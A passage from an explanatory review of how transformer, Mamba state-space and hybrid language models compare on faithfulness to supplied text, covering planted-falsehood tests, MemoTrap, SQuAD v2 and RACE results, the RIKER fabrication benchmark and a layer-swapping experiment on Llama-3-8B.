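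A model may use a line in the text more easily when it has no good answer from training than when it has a strong one. Across the four larger Mamba-Pythia pairs, Mamba followed the planted line in a 31-line text 60% of the time when it came first, 47% when it was in the middle and 64% when it came last. Pythia stayed between 94% and 98%. If Mamba ignored the line because the statement was implausible, the line's position shouldn't matter much. The pattern fits better with the line being stored weakly in Mamba's state and then overridden by a well-learned fact. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

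Sadi and colleagues also gave the largest pair 200 hard factual questions without any text. Each model answered 3 correctly, and on 182 questions both gave wrong answers. They conclude that removing attention did not change failures of recall, but with scores this close to zero, the test could hardly have detected a difference. Mamba recalled more of the 111 easier facts than Pythia in every pair, with 97 against 27 in one pair.

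### Whether repeating the falsehood is an error

Sadi and colleagues treat the planted statement as a defect in the input and count repeating it as an error. On that reading, attention makes a model more likely to repeat planted statements, and the state-space models are safer because they keep to what they learned in training.

The result is reversed if the models are judged on faithfulness. They were asked what the capital was according to the text, so "Sydney" is the faithful answer and "Canberra" is a contextual hallucination, even though it is true. With 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia failed to give the text's answer on 16 of 666 items (2.4%) and Mamba on 100 (15%). With 1.4 billion, Pythia failed on 18 (2.7%) and Mamba on 480 (72%). These counts slightly overstate the number of unfaithful answers because they include replies that mentioned both cities, which the scoring put in neither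 category.

As in other tests of knowledge conflict, whether Mamba's resistance to the text it is given helps or harms depends on the use. Some resistance would help if a search system might retrieve a planted falsehood, but Mamba's is a crude defence. It worked best where a name is closely tied to its subject, such as a famous book's author, and it would also make a model ignore a document that correctly updates an old fact.

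The experiment can't show that attention makes the difference, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in other parts of their layers and in their training settings. Within the Mamba family, repeated falsehoods fell from 542 at 790 million parameters to 186 at 1.4 billion, a much larger change than the gap between the architectures at 2.8 billion. With only one training run per model, the apparent effect of architecture could be partly due to chance. All the models are base models with at most 3 billion parameters, and instruction tuning could change how they respond to the instruction "use only the text".

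Results from an earlier study, *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024), agree with Sadi and colleagues when the models compared have matched training data. The study used MemoTrap, a test in which a model must give a well-known proverb an unusual ending. The transformer Pythia scored higher than the state-space model Mamba at all five sizes, for example 56.6% against 47.5% at 1.4 billion parameters. In another pair the order was reversed, with the state-space model FalconMamba scoring 58.8% and the transformer Falcon 38.9%. The study suggests that recurrent models may rely more on the context and less on memory, but FalconMamba and Falcon were trained differently, which may explain the reversal.

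### Putting a few attention layers back

A hybrid model combines a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. Waleffe and colleagues built one with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and 4 attention layers, and trained it on the same 3.5 trillion tokens as their other models. The table includes two tests with questions about a supplied passage. In one of them, SQuAD v2, some questions have no answer in the passage.

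| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over standard tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 39.5 | 37.7 | 39.7 |

Mamba-2 beat the transformer on average but did slightly worse on both reading tests, RACE and SQuAD v2. The hybrid made up the difference on RACE and clearly beat the transformer on SQuAD v2. After further training on long texts, it also looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues predict that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer when the context is long.

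So a few attention layers seem to be enough to look things up. *Zoology* also supports this, since adding a narrow form of attention to fewer than 10% of layers closed over 80% of the recall gap. Both results fit the finding that only about 3% to 6% of a transformer's heads do most of the copying from the context.

Combining information from several documents may be harder for hybrids. On 23 long-context tests, the hybrids with extended context matched or beat the transformers on average, but did poorly on three tests that required answers from several documents. None of these tests checks each claim in a longer response against its source.

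### A hybrid in a long-context test

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tests fabrication directly with RIKER, a benchmark from the software company Kamiwaza AI. A program creates a database of invented leases, employees and sales visits, then writes business documents from it, so the correct answers are known without human labels or a judge. About a tenth of the questions ask about people or details that do not appear in the documents, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answers anyway.

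Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, a hybrid, had the best result at the longest context. Three out of four of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state, and the fourth uses gated attention. IBM's Granite 4 Small and Tiny are also hybrids, with Mamba-2 layers. The other models in the table have no state-space layers.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
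| Qwen3-Next-80B (hybrid) | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.5% | 47.1% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Granite 4 Small (hybrid) | 59.1% | 39.6% | not tested |
| Granite 4 Tiny (hybrid) | 93.2% | 96.3% | not tested |

The table shows Qwen3-Next fabricating four times as often in short contexts (40.9%) as in longer ones, which would be strange if true. The 40.9% comes from about 11 questions, each asked eight times, and Roig attributes the anomaly to the small sample. A follow-up with four sets of 150 such questions gave 19.9%. Roig describes the follow-up documents as 128,000 tokens long, but the token counts imply about 32,000. If the documents were about 32,000 tokens long, the rate still fell at the longer length, but by much less than the table suggests.

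Qwen3-Next also had the highest overall accuracy of the eleven models tested at 200,000 tokens (77.6%), and it answered 88.8% of questions about a single document correctly. Having a fixed-size state in most layers evidently doesn't prevent a model from using very long documents. It did worse on questions that combine many documents, scoring 59.6%, and on 13.3% of those it kept generating text until it hit the length limit.

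RIKER can't show whether the hybrid design lowers fabrication. Qwen3-Next also has more parameters than Qwen3-30B and was trained differently, and either could explain its lower rates. Granite 4 Tiny, also a hybrid, fabricated an answer almost every time. Training can make a large difference even between closely related models. At 128,000 tokens, GLM-4.5 fabricated answers 7.9% of the time, while its successor, GLM-4.6, did so 22.9% of the time.

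The results also suggest that a hybrid's phone-book score may be a poor guide to how often it makes up answers. In the follow-up, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, but made up an answer 17.3% of the time when they didn't. GLM-4.5 was only slightly better at finding facts (96.7%), but made up an answer 2.1% of the time.

### Swapping layers in one model

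A fairer comparison gives both models the same training. Huang and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in Llama-3-8B with Mamba layers. In a second version, they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state. They trained the new or reset layers on the same text, then gave both versions the same instruction tuning. Their faithfulness score averages results on tasks such as summarization and reading comprehension.

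| Version of Llama-3-8B | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| A quarter replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Half of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Half replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 |

The versions with Mamba layers were about four points ahead before instruction tuning, which removed almost all of that lead. Comparing only the base models would have suggested that the hybrid was more faithful. This especially matters for the Differential Transformer, because its only published hallucination test used base models.

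Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other models. Instruction tuning raised the faithfulness scores of most transformers but not those of the state-space and hybrid models. The researchers suggest that recurrent models may already be faithful before tuning, or may need a different kind of tuning. The first explanation doesn't fit all their data, since the hybrid Jamba scored 39.8 before tuning, lower than the 46.2 of Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. Jamba's score fell to 32.9 after tuning, partly because its summarization score dropped sharply.

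Of these studies, the layer-swapping experiment comes closest to a controlled test of faithfulness in hybrid models, but it scores summaries by their overlap with a reference, which is a poor guide to faithfulness.
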